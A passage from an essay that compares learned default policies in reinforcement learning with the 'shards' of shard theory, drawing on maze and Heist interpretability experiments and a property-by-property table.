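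A later experiment on the cheese network helps to separate the two. Other researchers removed the maze's inner walls and put the cheese in different places. The cheese changed the mouse's direction when it was close but had hardly any effect when it was far away. Its effect on the later layers faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. Yet a simple classifier could tell from the activity of almost any layer whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was. The network therefore represents cheese that it doesn't act on. Something later in the network determines when the cheese affects the mouse's direction, and that is a better candidate for a shard than the channels that locate the cheese.

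The same experiment made the corner tendency look weaker. With no walls and no cheese, the mouse headed for the top right only near the edges, and its direction in the middle of the maze seemed arbitrary. An empty maze is very unlike the training mazes, so this is weak evidence of how the network normally behaves.

### Keys that share the same channels

Another follow-up used a game called Heist, in which an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network on the game, then tested it in a maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem. It still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. Much like the lever-pressing mice, the agent kept to a routine after the reason for it had gone.

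The same channels in the network responded to every key, and the overall level of activity indicated which key was the current target. When the researchers added 4.8 to every value in one layer, the agent went for the green key first 94% of the time. Such a large change takes the network outside its normal range, so it may not show how the agent usually picks a target.

This result counts against Millidge's version of shard theory, which predicts that fairly separate parts of the network produce different behaviours. It counts less against the looser claim that context determines which tendency guides behaviour. Together, the maze studies support context-dependent influences in two small networks, but they don't show that reinforcement generally splits a network into shards.

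### Comparing defaults with shards, property by property

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between learned default policies and shards, so the judgements in this table are new. They cover a default that is distilled from rewarded policies but isn't given the goal, SPiRL's skill prior, OPAL's decoder, a frozen robot policy that the agent steers by choosing its noise, and the default in Piray and Daw's model of habit.

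| Property of a shard | Goal-blind default | SPiRL prior | OPAL decoder | Steered frozen policy | Piray and Daw's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on context | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Formed by reinforcement | Holds indirectly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds indirectly |
| Adds to other influences | Holds in theory | Holds in theory | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Competes with several others | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
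| Steers towards outcomes | Partly | Untested | Untested | Partly | Fails |
| Shapes what is later reinforced | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Part of the finished agent | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Each of the five defaults gives different outputs in different states, but shard theory predicts a stronger dependence on context. The *Atomic Claims* post describes shards as inactive most of the time, and active only in situations that resemble the ones that formed them.

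A default policy π0 influences a KL-penalised agent only through differences in log π0 between actions, so a default that gives every action the same probability has effectively no influence. XQCfD's default comes close to the shard pattern, because it is confident near the recorded states and almost uniform elsewhere. The behaviour-cloned Gaussian policies that Rudner and colleagues studied do the opposite and become most confident where they have no data, so a shard like that would be most active in situations the agent had never experienced.

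SPiRL and OPAL learn from recordings without rewards, and the frozen robot policies mostly copy demonstrations. Whether this rules them out as shards depends on what counts as reinforcement. Udell treats supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the model's outputs don't affect what it observes next.

There is some mathematical support for this. If a policy gives each action a score and the agent takes action a, a policy-gradient step changes the score of each action v in proportion to

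A(s,a) · ( 1[v = a] − π(v|s) ),

where A is the advantage of the action taken. Behavioural cloning uses the same expression without A, so it treats every recorded action as if it had an advantage of 1.

But leaving out the advantage removes the selection that Udell's account relies on. The baby's twitches fade because they don't reliably lead to sugar. In a cloned policy, a demonstrator's fidget is reinforced as much as a successful grasp, as happened with the robot policies that learned people's pauses. Parrot and QDOS restore some selection, because Parrot learns only from successful attempts and QDOS gives more weight to recordings that earned more reward.

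Goal-blind defaults copy policies that reward has already shaped, so reward influences them indirectly. The same is true of Piray and Daw's default, which copies the agent's own choices.

The best KL-penalised policy scores each action by adding log π0 and Q/α, which has the same form as a sum of shard scores. Shards are supposed to be added inside the agent, whereas the penalty only describes the policy that training aims for. The trained agent is a single network that approximates the sum and may not compute the two terms separately. Piray and Daw's agent, however, does combine its default with the values each time it makes a decision.

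OPAL's decoder and the steered robot policies turn a code into a movement, without adding to the scores given to actions. DICE-RL adds a correction to the movement itself. If a frozen policy outputs −1 and the correction is 1, the robot carries out 0, even if neither the policy nor the correction favours that action. Competing shards would instead make −1 or some other action more probable.

**Competition.** Each design in the table has only one default, which competes only with the task's reward. The default may well contain several tendencies, such as reaching for the kettle and reaching for the microwave, but it averages their probabilities, whereas if shards add their scores, one shard can effectively rule out an action. ASPiRe is the exception among robot designs, because it adds the scores of several priors, with weights that depend on the state.

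It's hard to tell from behaviour whether a default aims at an outcome. The goal-blind ant that received the box's position went to the box from wherever it started, so it wasn't replaying a fixed sequence of movements. A frozen robot policy with constant noise likewise picked up a block from different positions. But both may have learned a suitable movement for each position without representing where the movements lead.

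The *Atomic Claims* post describes policy-gradient agents in a similar way. Training first strengthens actions that lead directly to reward, then actions that lead to the states where those rewarded actions are possible, until the agent has a local rule for every familiar state. The agent then reaches the goal by doing what usually comes next.

SPiRL's skills are even less responsive to changes in the environment, since the arm carries out all ten actions even if the kettle slips. A default could in principle be much more sophisticated. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) refers to work on another agent that had no built-in planner but had learned to search for plans over long stretches of time. A default distilled from such an agent might inherit some of this ability, but the designs in the table haven't been tested for this.

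A default affects which actions the agent tries and therefore which ones reward can later strengthen. All five resemble shards in this respect, and those that keep learning resemble them most closely. For example, a goal-blind default leads the ant to the box, the ant earns reward for pushing it, and the default then copies the improved policy. SPiRL's prior and the frozen policies also influence what the agent learns, but they stay fixed during that learning.

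Chan expected imitation of people and large-scale pretraining to solve many of the exploration problems that make an agent's values depend on its early experience. A default learned from recordings reduces the role of luck in what the agent first tries, but it also makes the agent depend more on what the recordings contain. For example, the agents whose prior was trained only on grasping couldn't place an object.

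None of these defaults plans strategically, as the shards do in Udell's law school example. A KL-penalised agent may avoid states where it would have to keep departing from its default, which has a similar effect. But it does so because its value estimates include the later penalties, and the default only determines the size of those penalties.

A default is part of the finished agent if deleting it changes how the agent acts. Deleting the decoder or the frozen policy leaves the robot unable to turn its codes into movements. Deleting the default network used for a KL penalty leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, because only the training algorithm used it. SPiRL has both kinds of component, since its agent still needs the decoder after training but no longer needs the prior.

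The agent's network may still have learned the default's preferences. SPiRL's policy, for example, starts as a copy of the prior. If so, the shard would be whatever part of the policy network carries those preferences, and the default would be a cause of the shard.

### The case for the analogy

The goal-blind ant is the best robotic example of the analogy. The ant learned to push the box because it was rewarded for doing so, and its default absorbed the tendency. Seeing the box now brings out that tendency even in tasks with a different goal, though a large enough reward for doing something else can override it. Piray and Daw's default keeps influencing each decision after training, which the ant's default does not. Most skill-based defaults would easily meet Udell's minimum standard for a shard, which is a cue that triggers a fixed sequence of behaviour.

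The comparison could also help shard theorists, who have lacked the formal model that Chan asked for. In the mathematics of default policies, the strength of a tendency determines how large a value gap is needed to override it. If a shard behaved like a default, it should therefore lose influence at a predictable rate as the stakes rise.

The maze results are compatible with this. The statistical model that Mini and colleagues fitted to the mouse's choices adds up contributions to the log odds of going for the cheese, which is the same form as the shard formula. But they chose that form because it is standard, so the model's moderate success doesn't confirm that the network works this way.

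### The case against it

Addition is a weak test, because we can always move a default into the reward function. At α = 0.5, the robot that lifts the kettle 77% of the time might have the nine-to-one default and value pushing 0.5 more than lifting, or have a uniform default and value lifting 0.6 more than pushing. We can't tell from this behaviour alone whether it has a lifting shard, a preference for lifting, or neither. We would have to change the rewards and see how its behaviour changes, or look inside the network.

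The word "shard" is loosely defined, which makes the problem worse. If a shard is any context-dependent influence on decisions with some history of reinforcement, then shards produce almost everything a trained network does, and finding that a default policy is a shard would tell us nothing new. The *Atomic Claims* post agrees that reinforcement learning produces such influences, but reports difficulty deriving non-obvious, falsifiable predictions from the definition. It also reports that Turner has said calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake. Udell thought the programme would probably not succeed.

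A stricter definition makes the analogy more informative but much weaker. If shards must pursue things the agent represents in its world model, as Chan's second thesis proposes, the evidence from ants and robot arms is far too weak to show that learned defaults qualify. If shards must be strengthened by their own past success, SPiRL's prior, OPAL's decoder and most frozen policies don't qualify, because they learn by copying other agents' behaviour, without reward.

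Under Millidge's definition, training with a default creates a shard if it leaves a separable part in the agent's network that carries the default's preferences. The methods that Mini and colleagues used on the mouse could help test this in a KL-penalised agent, but nobody seems to have tried this.
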